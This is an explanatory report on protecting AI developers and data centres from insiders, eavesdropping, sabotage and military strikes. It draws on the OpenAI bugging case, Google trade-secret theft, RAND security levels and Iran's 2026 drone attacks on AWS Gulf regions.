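Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The judge set the trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

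His motive is still unknown. At first Judge Alex Tse kept him in jail as a flight risk. Prosecutors wrote in a filing for that hearing that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, as quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. The defence later argued that the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors say their investigation continues and may lead to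 more serious charges, but for now the case is not an established example of state espionage.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose badge a colleague allegedly scanned while Ding was in China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the indictment charged him with four counts of theft of trade secrets. It alleged that he had moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with two AI companies in China. Prosecutors later added charges, and in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

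Ding's job gave him access to Google's network, and the files left over that network, so he didn't need a hidden device or entry to a restricted room. A camera over his desk would have shown what looked like ordinary work. The controls that matter in such a case are on the data: limits on who can open a file, alerts when someone opens unusually many, and blocks on copying files to outside accounts.

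Both cases do involve business outside the company. Ding hid his connection with the Chinese firms, and CNBC described Alfozan as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm. A partnership like that is legal and proves nothing about the charge against him, but an employer would want to know about it before giving someone access to sensitive work.

### Why know-how is harder to confine than weights

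RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, published before the arrest at OpenAI, describes a similar problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain a developer's know-how, many of which don't involve hacking. The experts they consulted rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs (OC1) to the top state operations (OC5). The risks include employees accidentally revealing something at a conference or over dinner.

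These ratings are the opinions of twenty experts, half of whom took part remotely. The experts answered yes or no for each route, and the researchers converted the totals into a five-point scale. The ratings can't show how often each kind of leak happens. But the finding seems plausible, because an amateur who can't break into a well-run data centre can still listen to a conversation.

According to the report, how hard an insight is to protect depends on how large and complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. The first three factors make weights easier to protect. A training method may exist in code, documents and memories at once, so securing one of these leaves the other two exposed. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

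A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a frontier model's weights by weeks would let a month of meeting transcripts through in a moment. An hour of clearly recorded speech takes up about 30 megabytes, so one terabyte, only part of the weights, can hold more than 30,000 hours of meetings. An hour's transcript is about 9,000 words, or roughly 50 kilobytes. Someone could also carry a recorder out in a pocket, which a limit on network traffic would not prevent.

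A listener can gain a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company that is a year behind in know-how needs nearly three times as much computing power to match its rivals' results. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned of it before publication could have made its own models far more usable.

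Some insights give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before a better method replaces them or a competitor has the same idea, while others stay valuable for years. This is a reason not to restrict access to every insight, since heavy restrictions on one that will soon be public slow down the company's own researchers more than its rivals.

RAND's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five categories of attacker. The first two are mostly good ordinary practice. ISL3 adds formal rules on which information is sensitive, a programme for detecting insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. RAND expects that a company could do all this and still look like a normal company. ISL4 and ISL5 add isolated and shielded workplaces, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Some of these measures may be impossible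 without a government's help.

A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. RAND gives the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how. That can be reasonable, but it leaves the company exposed to a recorder in the executive conference room. An insider counts as OC3 even with a home-made device and almost no budget. The recorder is therefore a good reason to reach ISL3, but a weaker reason to build the shielded rooms that come at higher levels, because soundproof walls don't stop a microphone that is already inside.

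### What works against someone already inside

With compartments in place, a bug in an ordinary team's meeting room picks up only that team's work. Executives are more exposed because they need to hear about every project and discuss them in the same few rooms. Those rooms, and the calendars that show who meets where, deserve much stricter rules than the rest of the office. According to the complaint, Alfozan repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Most companies let all staff see this sort of information for convenience, but hiding the executives' part would inconvenience very few people.

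A ban on personal devices such as phones, watches and recorders in a sensitive room mainly stops careless people. Someone determined will ignore it unless there is a locker outside and screening at the door, like the full-body screening at Microsoft's data halls. Lockers and screening are manageable for two or three rooms, but they would be miserable for a whole office of software engineers, who carry several devices each and have visitors all day, and people would find ways round them.

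Room sweeps are searches for hidden electronics, by eye and with instruments. A sweep limits how long a hidden device can record, though it can't prevent the recording. If a team searches a room every 14 days, a device planted at a random moment runs for a week on average, assuming the next search finds it. Daily checks of a few important rooms cut that to half a day in those rooms. An insider who knows the timetable can remove the device before a search, so searches should come at irregular times.

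A two-person rule requires two authorised people for a sensitive action, such as copying the weights. Using Nevo's figure of a 2 per cent chance that any one employee would steal, the chance that two employees picked at random both would is 0.02 times 0.02, or one in 2,500. The real chance is higher, because thieves choose their partners. People also do favours for colleagues without suspecting anything, like the badge scan alleged in Ding's case, so the second person has to understand what they are approving and feel free to refuse. The rule does not protect knowledge that an employee carries in memory.

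Vetting is the only one of these measures that can begin before a person has access. Employers can check references, past jobs, debts and outside interests when they hire, and repeat some of the checks later, because people's circumstances change. A single check offers limited protection. Alfozan had been at OpenAI for more than a year when the device turned up, and Ding hid the connection that would have exposed him.

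### What vetting costs the staff

Even good checks mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that three of a company's 3,000 employees would steal from it, and that a check catches 90 per cent of thieves but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everybody else. It will flag two or three thieves and about 150 honest people. Asking those 150 some further questions in private does little harm, but quietly keeping them off the best projects damages their careers and probably loses the company some of the researchers it was trying to protect.

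Nationality is a poor filter for finding thieves, even on generous assumptions. Foreign ties can matter, because a government can threaten an employee's parents if they live within its reach, and government vetting looks closely at such ties for that reason. But suppose 300 of the 3,000 employees come from countries that worry the security team, and that thieves are ten times as common among them, one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. That group would contain three thieves and 297 honest people, while the other 2,700 employees would include two or three more thieves whom nobody is watching.

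The US Justice Department began its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2018 and ended it in 2022 after years of complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists because of their ties to China. Frontier AI developers recruit from all over the world, so they would feel the effects of such suspicion sooner than most employers. People who expect to be treated as suspects can work elsewhere, perhaps for a competitor in the country the security team was worried about.

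Alfozan's case shows how hard it can be to judge foreign ties. Prosecutors pointed out that a Saudi military official had rebooked the flight out of the United States for Alfozan's wife and son. His lawyer answered that the official was married to the wife's sister, and that Alfozan's wife had left because of a visa problem. The Saudi consulate's involvement is harder to explain away. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bail, which Tse called "problematic". But plenty of honest employees have a relative in a foreign army, and many would call their consulate if they were arrested abroad.

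A fairer rule would be based on what people do and apply to everyone. Every employee with access to sensitive work, including the chief executive, would declare outside jobs, investments and offers from foreign governments. The company would record every visit to a restricted room and have someone read the records. Anyone who lost access would be told why and could appeal. The few people who handle the weights or hear every secret would still need closer checks, and those checks will still burden someone with family in Riyadh or Beijing more than someone whose parents live in Ohio. The company can at least tell candidates so before they take the job, and offer help to employees whose relatives come under pressure, so that reporting a threat doesn't end a career.

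## An inspection by former special forces, and sabotage on the ground

A saboteur at a data centre wants to stop the machines, unlike the people accused in the OpenAI cases, who allegedly wanted to hurt staff or eavesdrop on them. In November 2024, some Americans with professional experience of sabotage walked round a working AI data centre and considered how they would attack it.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes the visit. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI security. They went with a team of intelligence professionals and former members of "Tier 1" special forces, the most selective units in the American military. The site held a hyperscaler's AI clusters, and the published version of the report hides most other details about the site. The brothers later interviewed people responsible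 for security at data centres that hyperscalers own and run.

The visitors asked which company had built the place and where the minerals in its chips came from. They found the protection uneven. For example, photographing the data halls was hard, but something else, redacted in the report, was easy. The brothers compare this to fitting the most secure windows in the world and leaving the front door open.

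### A $20,000 attack on a $2 billion site

One former special forces operator estimated that a strike on a key part of such a site would cost under $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. When the brothers asked the site's security lead how long it would take to get the place running again, he replied, "A year? Six months at least." From these two answers, they conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could close a $2 billion data centre for more than six months. They withheld the target and the method at the request of the people who described them.

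Harris and Harris also say the weakness is easy to fix. One of the operators said that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. For new sites, the report recommends involving people with this kind of experience at the design stage. They could first attack a small prototype, perhaps a single GPU or a group of eight, so that the builders can correct faults before repeating them across a whole site.

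The brothers don't expect anyone to build an impenetrable data centre, but they want victims to be able to work out who attacked them, so that attackers have to fear retaliation. The threat of retaliation is more likely to deter a government, which has a lot to lose, than a lone attacker. It also works only if the evidence survives, so the operator has to keep copies of its camera footage and entry records off site.

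### How far to trust the figure

The claim rests on spoken estimates from two unnamed people about one site, and the brothers say security practices vary widely between data centres. They cite no independent check, and because they withhold the method, an engineer who reads the report can't work out whether the attack would succeed.

The $20,000 price is probably the weaker half of the claim, because it assumes that the attacker already has the parts and leaves out years of training. On RAND's scale, that sum falls between the budgets of an OC2 professional and an OC3 gang. But a government paid to train the person who gave the price, and an amateur with the same money might fail.

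The repair estimate deserves more trust, because the security lead knew his own site. But he may have wanted a bigger budget, and he was giving a quick answer to a hypothetical question. Some sites could also run part of their equipment while crews repaired the rest.

Comparing $20,000 with $2 billion also exaggerates the damage, because the attack would not destroy the whole site. If a $2 billion data centre has a useful life of five years, six idle months would waste about $200 million, which is still ten thousand times the cost of the attack, even before repairs.

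Another reason for caution is that the firm behind the report may benefit from its findings. In the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo notes that the report does not argue for or against a government project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But much of the report is a plan for how such a project should work, and it says the country needs to start building the secure facilities "yesterday". Finding that existing data centres are unfit helps to make that case, and the firm, which advises the government on AI security, could expect some of the work. The figure may still be right, but a second team's opinion would be worth having.

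Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could upgrade them to the necessary level. This seems to conflict with the promise of cheap additions, but both may be true, because an addition that stops the cheapest attack may do nothing against a state that spends a hundred times as much.

TIME also printed a reply from OpenAI, but it addressed a separate allegation, not the sabotage estimate. A former OpenAI researcher had described two weaknesses that could let a state steal model weights, and said the company had left one of them unaddressed for months after it came up on Slack. OpenAI answered that it was "not entirely clear" what the claims referred to, that they appeared outdated, and that a committee of its board oversees its security programme. Neither side published enough detail to settle the matter.

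One second-hand account, if accurate, supports that estimate. According to Perrigo, the brothers also learned of an actual attack on a similar data centre, which would have shut it down for months if it had succeeded.

An operator doesn't need to know whether the right price is $20,000 or $200,000. Suppose an inspection and the additions cost $1 million per site, and a six-month stoppage costs $200 million. The spending breaks even if it prevents one successful attack for every 200 sites, and many operators would accept those odds.

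### Repair time and spares

The former operators gave the cost of the attack, but the story is alarming because of the security lead's answer. If he had said "a week", few people would have repeated the story.

Repair time matters as much as physical barriers because expected downtime is the chance of losing a piece of equipment multiplied by its replacement time. Suppose a site has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a vital piece of equipment that takes 100 weeks to replace. Its expected loss is two weeks a year. A better fence that halves the chance saves one of those weeks. A spare that cuts the replacement time to five weeks reduces the expected loss to less than a day a year, and it also helps after a fire, a storm or an ordinary breakdown.

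A wait of a hundred weeks is realistic for large power equipment. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the power station, the grid and the customer, are the best-documented example. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that the wait for one has grown in four years from about six months to more than two years. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity models at up to four years, pv magazine USA (2026) reported in May.

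Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there is no shortage of transformers. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the first engineering drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they stick to familiar suppliers. Tarver adds 12 to 15 per cent to the factory price, so he has a financial reason to say this. Even if he is right, a data centre that lost a transformer and had no spare could wait more than a year for a replacement.

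The wait for transformers may get longer before it improves. Tuddenham reports a Johns Hopkins University study which found that the United States would be almost 15 per cent short of transformers over the next four years if electricity demand stays high, and about 25 per cent short if a trade disruption also cuts off materials. Supply would be sufficient if demand grew modestly. Manufacturers are building factories, including a Siemens Energy plant in North Carolina that should start production in early 2027 and a Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia due by 2028.

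Keeping spare transformers is difficult. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a set of slides published by the grid operator PJM, says that manufacturers make an average of only about 1.3 large transformers per design, so at least seven in ten designs are built only once. The largest transformers weigh about 400 tons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid* concludes that large units are too expensive and too customised for utilities to store in meaningful numbers.

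A company that builds many similar data centres can order one equipment design for all of them and share the spares more easily than a utility with decades of mismatched equipment. If ten sites each have a 2 per cent chance a year of needing the shared spare, and breakdowns are independent, as they mostly are, the chance that two or more sites need it in the same year is under 2 per cent. But a coordinated attack on several sites could use up the spares at once, and a spare stored next to the original may burn with it.

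Spare equipment doesn't help when the outside grid is down, so a site also needs backup power. According to *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. Some operators have begun to build their own substations, which at least lets them choose the guards and the spare equipment.

Money can also shorten the wait. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, expects manufacturers to deliver first to "whoever can pay the highest premium". An AI company can probably outbid a small-town utility. The company then recovers sooner, but the town waits longer for its own replacement, and the delay affects people who have never used the company's products.

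### Metcalf and the rule that followed

At about 1 a.m. on 16 April 2013, unknown attackers opened fire on the Metcalf electricity substation near San Jose, California. They fired for about 19 minutes and hit 17 transformers, according to *New regulations put utilities on the clock for physical security improvements* (McCarter, 2014). They left before police arrived, and investigators never identified a suspect, so they did not achieve attribution, which is the Harris brothers' goal.

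The response came too late, but the grid's resilience limited the harm. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that grid officials avoided a blackout by routing power around the substation, and that crews needed 27 days to repair it. That is a long time, but much shorter than the wait for 17 new transformers would have been.

The political response took longer than the repairs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, ordered a physical security rule in March 2014, nearly a year after the attack. By then, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, a former FERC chairman had discussed the attack in press interviews and four senators had started asking questions. The process then moved quickly, and FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) approved the rule, known as CIP-014, on 20 November.

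CIP-014 requires grid owners to identify their critical sites, assess the threats to them and carry out a security plan. An outside reviewer must check each step. FERC also wanted the details kept confidential so that they wouldn't help the next attacker.

NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, limited the rule to the few substations and control centres whose loss could make the wider grid unstable or start a chain of failures. A substation that supplies one data centre may fall outside it, however much the computers are worth, because only the effect on the grid counts.

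Morgan Lewis' *Registered Entities Expect a Significant Increase in NERC's Focus on Physical Security* (2023) says the rule had not been significantly revised since its adoption, although later attacks had cut off power to thousands of customers. FERC told NERC to review it in December 2022. The Metcalf attack led to a binding rule within 20 months, which is fast for a regulator, but the rule protects the system against collapse and leaves many individual customers exposed to outages.

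### The 2021 plot to bomb an Amazon data centre

On 8 January 2021 somebody contacted the FBI about alarming posts on a militia forum, according to FOX 4's *Tipster warned FBI about North Texas man accused of plotting* (2021). The posts led investigators to Seth Pendley, a 28-year-old from Wichita Falls, Texas, who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia.

According to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Sentenced to 10 Years for Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, Pendley told a confidential source about the plan in January. In late February he sent a list of possible targets and said he hoped a successful attack would "kill off about 70% of the internet". He believed that the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies used the servers, and he wanted to provoke a reaction that would turn Americans against their government. In March the source introduced him to a supposed explosives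 supplier, who was an undercover FBI employee. On 8 April, three months after the tip, agents arrested Pendley after he loaded inert devices that he thought were bombs into his car. He pleaded guilty in June and was sentenced to ten years in prison in October.

Amazon's fences and guards played no part in this, and nobody can tell whether they would have stopped him or whether he would have found explosives without the FBI's help. No single data centre carries anything like 70 per cent of the internet, so the plan would not have achieved its aim, but it could have killed the technicians and guards on duty.

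The tip and the undercover operation worked because Pendley posted in public, confided in a stranger and tried to buy bombs from another. The professionals the Harris brothers had in mind would presumably do none of these things, so the site would have to rely on its own defences.

Arrests also make policing look more effective than it is, because the plots that reach the newspapers are the ones police uncover. According to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank American Security Project, data centres rarely report physical intrusions to the authorities or the public because no rule requires them to. Outsiders therefore hear about failed plots like Pendley's but can't count the intruders who got in and escaped.

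### Who should pay, and who should coordinate

Public money funded the investigation of Pendley, but data-centre owners buy their own fences and mostly decide how good they should be. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security requirements for data centres.

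An owner has good reason to protect a $2 billion building. But if hospitals or banks lose a service that runs there, they and their customers bear most of the loss. The owner is therefore likely to spend less on security than the public would want, which is the strongest argument for government involvement. That argument supports public money or rules for the part of the risk that other people bear, but not paying a very rich company to guard its own property.

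So far the government has mainly offered advice. Bloomberg Government found that the FBI had increased its contact with data-centre owners, and that members of an industry group for sharing threat information regularly dealt with the bureau's Northern Virginia field office. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies protect essential services, had planned to study how a data-centre failure might spread to sectors such as healthcare. A partial government shutdown halted that work, and the industry group's director, Scott Algeier, said CISA had been largely silent since.

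Algeier testified at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 29 April 2026, weeks after drones had hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The witnesses said the federal government should do more to recognise what an attack on data centres could do and to prevent one. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, complained that the debate was all about building data centres, and said their "cyber and physical resilience" deserved equal attention. The subcommittee had announced the hearing as being about cyber threats to telecoms networks, data centres and satellites, so physical measures such as fences and spare parts were at best a side issue.

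The most popular proposal is to designate AI data centres as critical infrastructure. The United States recognises 16 such sectors, including energy and water, each with a lead federal agency. Data centres fall under several of them. American Security Project wants to make AI data centres the seventeenth, with CISA in charge, federal minimum standards and mandatory incident reporting. It points out that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation would designate the whole AI sector, including model developers and chip makers. A lead agency could share threat intelligence and use emergency powers to secure scarce supplies, which might include the equipment that takes two years to arrive.

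The government has turned down similar requests. In 2024 it declined to make space a separate sector. Officials said space was already part of so many other sectors that a separate designation made no sense. The same objection applies to data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, whereas no authority covers the risks of AI on the necessary scale. That is a fair answer, but designation alone wouldn't add guards at any site. The think tank's plan would also give the lead to CISA, which fell silent during the shutdown, so its request for more CISA money and staff matters at least as much as the designation.

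Cost is a weaker objection than it appears. The American Security Project estimates that AI data centres need at least $2 billion of extra spending on cyber and physical defences by 2030. That equals the value of the single site in the Harris brothers' example, and 0.4 per cent of the $500 billion the think tank wants for additional computing. The estimate is shaky, though, because it cites a commercial guide to data centre costs.

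Regulation is the more serious worry. The same think tank complains that overlapping rules already slow construction and concentrate the market in fewer companies. New standards would add to that burden unless they replaced some of the existing rules, and the paperwork would be much harder for a small operator to handle than for Amazon.

Britain designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The government promised a dedicated team to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and help coordinating the emergency services. It did not impose new security duties on the owners at that point, and in April 2026 Bloomberg Government still listed Britain among the countries considering new cybersecurity requirements. Designation can evidently come without much regulation, at least for a year or two.

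A trade might suit both the government and AI companies better. In the talk *Compute in America*, Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, proposes "special compute zones" where the government would speed up energy permits for companies that meet AI security standards. Developers badly want power, so many would probably accept, and the government would mainly have to process permits faster. But the offer appeals only to companies that still need a permit, and the data centre that the former special forces operators visited was already running.

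## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and the limits of backup sites

In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf from the air, not with the small ground team that the former special forces operators had pictured. The Stack, a technology news site, described it as apparently the first physical attack on a hyperscaler's data centre. The war had begun in February with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces.

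Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs one region in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain. Each region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres and designed to keep running if another zone fails. Iran put two of the three Emirati zones out of action within a day, and by April it had also disrupted two zones in Bahrain.

### From hours to months

Status notices from AWS (2026) are the best record, although they give only the company's account. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on 1 March, objects struck a data centre in the UAE and started a fire. AWS first called this "a localized power issue" and expected to recover within hours. Early the next morning it reported trouble in Bahrain, and three minutes later it reported more trouble in the UAE, which turned out to be in a second zone. The company did not mention drones until about 36 hours after its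 first notice. Drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE, and another had come down near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it.

On 2 March AWS expected repairs to take "at least a day". Drones hit its Bahrain region again a few weeks later, and the last reported strike came in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. On 30 April AWS said that restoring normal operations would take several months in both countries.

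On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore any data that customers had kept only in the first Emirati zone to be hit or only in Bahrain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* understates the loss by describing it as data from two facilities. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) shows that it covers the whole Bahrain region.

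In mid-November AWS still listed both regions as disrupted. In September it was still trying to recover data from the other two Emirati zones, including the one that had kept running in the first days of March. It is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

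Customers who believed AWS's first notices would have waited for the power to come back. AWS could hardly have known more at the time, since nobody can inspect a building while firefighters control it. But anyone with important data at a damaged site should start moving it at once, whatever the estimated recovery time.

### Structure, power and water

AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage. Tom's Hardware also reported that shock waves damaged sensitive equipment and that cooling systems failed.

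Backup generators could not prevent the outage at the first site, because the fire department shut off all power, including the generators, while crews fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, citing Business Insider, reports that water from putting out the fires rose to more than an inch inside one Emirati data centre, and that the damage there knocked out more than a dozen racks of cloud servers along with other equipment. Staff had to evacuate. A safety system meant for accidents added to the loss. It may still have prevented more damage than it caused, because a fire left to burn could have destroyed the entire hall, but AWS has not published a breakdown of the fire and water damage.

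Cheap ways to limit water damage include floor drains, raised racks, and pipes divided into sections so that water flows only where there is a fire. Gas systems put out fires without wetting the servers, but they need a closed room, and a drone strike may have left a hole in the wall.

A damaged site stays closed until the slowest repair is finished. An electrician may reconnect a cable in a day, but soaked servers need replacing, and Tom's Hardware expected the chip shortage to slow that down. It also pointed out that if Amazon started repairs during an uneasy truce, the new equipment might be hit too.

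### Why the zones failed together

Amazon keeps the zones of a region "a meaningful distance" apart but within 100 kilometres of each other, with very fast links between them (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press). The limit keeps delays short. Light in a glass fibre covers 100 kilometres and back in about a thousandth of a second, so a bank can write each payment to two zones at once without customers noticing a delay. If the second copy were 5,000 kilometres away, every payment would have to wait at least fifty times as long.

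Spacing zones 100 kilometres or less apart is enough for most accidents, such as a fire in one building. On 1 March the design worked as intended. Amazon's main storage service, S3, which can survive the complete loss of one zone, carried on normally, and customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. When the second zone failed, S3 began to return errors at a high rate, and for a time nobody could start new machines anywhere in the region, even in the zone that Iran had not hit.

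Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that were supposed to back each other up. A small calculation gives an idea of how much it matters. Take three zones that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of each other. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. (The calculation is slightly pessimistic, because two failures in the same year need not overlap.) Now add a 1 per cent yearly chance of a military campaign that hits two zones. The chance of joint failure rises to about 1.03 per cent, more than 30 times as high, although each zone is as well built as before. If the company then made every zone ten times more reliable against fires and power cuts, the accidental part would fall to about 3 in a million and the total would still be about 1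 per cent.

These percentages are illustrative, and no one has a reliable estimate of the yearly risk of war in the Gulf. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers, because once the accidental risk is tiny, almost any plausible risk of war is larger.

A backup site's value against attack depends on whether the same enemy has the range and the motive to hit both sites. Moving the backup to another Gulf country would not have helped much. Bahrain is several hundred kilometres from the Emirati sites, yet the two regions were disrupted within a day of each other. Switching to another provider would not have reliably reduced the shared risk either. 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) reports that in March Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared sites in the Middle East linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to be legitimate targets.

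AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". That is a fair description of the design, which the company never presented as protection against air raids. Still, many customers had apparently assumed that three availability zones were all the backup they needed.

### What the distant copies saved

Copies in other regions did work. According to AWS, most customers resumed operations elsewhere, either by restoring backups or by copying out data they could still reach. In a notice, *AWS* (2026), Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for businesses, told customers who already replicated their data to switch to another region.

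Customers without a distant copy had about a month to leave Bahrain. AWS began urging them to go when the first zone failed in March, and most did so before the second failed in April and took the whole region down, leaving the rest stuck. In early September, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) told the database company's customers that their Bahrain systems could no longer run or be moved, and that data held only there could not be recovered. A month is a long warning in a war, and customers should not plan on getting that much again.

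National laws may have stopped some customers from moving their data abroad. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, describes government agencies, banks and hospitals that must keep data inside the country, and so had to either break the law or wait for a damaged region to recover. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem all reported outages, though Christian doesn't say how many of them these laws had stopped from moving their data.

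These laws exist for good reasons, since a government may not want foreign courts or spies to reach its citizens' medical records. But a law that forbids every foreign copy rules out the only kind of backup that a war at home can't destroy. Christian expects that some governments may have to amend the rules. A possible compromise is to let a bank keep an encrypted copy abroad, which the foreign host couldn't read because the key would stay at home, with spare keys in several safe places.

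Distant backups cost money even in peacetime. A nightly copy is cheap but can lose a day's transactions, while a continuous one uses more storage and network capacity. The customer also needs machines to run on after the move. On the first day, AWS warned of longer waits for machines in the undamaged Emirati zones because many customers wanted them at once.

### AI models can move, but chips can't

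A frontier model's weights could easily have survived these strikes if the developer had kept a copy at a distant site. Copying two terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes under half an hour. During training, the developer can also send each checkpoint there, so that a strike destroys only the work done since the last checkpoint.

The developer also has to guard that second copy against theft, so it should set up the copy, and a secure route for transferring it, well in advance. Ordinary cloud customers could reasonably move their data out in a hurry in March. An AI developer that did the same might have to switch off the outgoing-data limits that protect its weights during a war, when a state's hackers would be watching closely.

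The chips are much harder to back up. A company with two equal sites must hold half its chips in reserve to keep its full service after losing either site. With five equal sites, it must reserve only a fifth. The company can use the reserve for research and interrupt that research in an emergency. This arrangement suits inference, the work of answering users' questions, because a fairly small group of chips can produce an answer at any site that has the weights.

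Training doesn't divide up so well, because its chips have to stay in constant contact. A few thousand spare chips at each of five sites are a poor substitute for one large cluster. After a strike, the checkpoint would be safe, but the developer might have nowhere to load it. The developer could free up another large cluster by stopping another project. Otherwise it would have to wait for new chips and the transformers and cooling equipment needed to run them.

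The Gulf strikes are only indirect evidence about this, because AWS's sites there mainly served ordinary cloud customers. The services AWS listed as disrupted in both countries included Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, a set of tools for building and training them. A business using Bedrock could presumably move to another region like any other cloud customer. Replacing a bombed frontier training cluster would probably take much longer, though nobody has had to do it yet.

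### What insurers charge

War-risk insurance premiums give a rough measure of the danger. An executive at the insurance broker Aon says that $100 million of cover against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the fighting and $5 million in early April (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). At those rates, the annual premium for a data centre that cost $2 billion to build would rise from $5 million to $100 million, and five years at the higher rate would add up to a quarter of the construction cost.

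If insurers only wanted to break even and every claim were for the full amount, a rate of 5 per cent would imply one total loss every 20 years. The real risk is probably lower, because insurers add a margin, and they add a bigger one when they are frightened and have few competitors. They also charge more because one Iranian campaign could bring claims from dozens of customers in the same week, whereas burglaries and kitchen fires arrive a few at a time. The April price therefore reflects insurers' fear as well as the danger, and it may have fallen since.

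For the biggest projects, the limit on cover may matter more than the price. Even before the war, a data-centre developer could buy at most about $3 billion of this insurance for one property. The first phase of the UAE's new AI campus costs $30 billion, so if it counted as a single property, its backers could have insured at most about a tenth of it.

### The Emirati campus and OpenAI's lease

The UAE and the United States announced the campus during President Trump's visit in May 2025. It was to have 5 gigawatts of capacity on ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. Its first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank among the partners.

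In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its location on a map, which had not been public. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and had already been attacked by Iran. Being close to the base now looks like a risk, though the base's defences may also give the campus some protection.

The UAE will now probably spread its AI data centre project over several sites around the country, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are also considering air defences and underground buildings. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some extra protection. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and couldn't establish how close the new plan was to completion. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that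 it continuously reviews the details.

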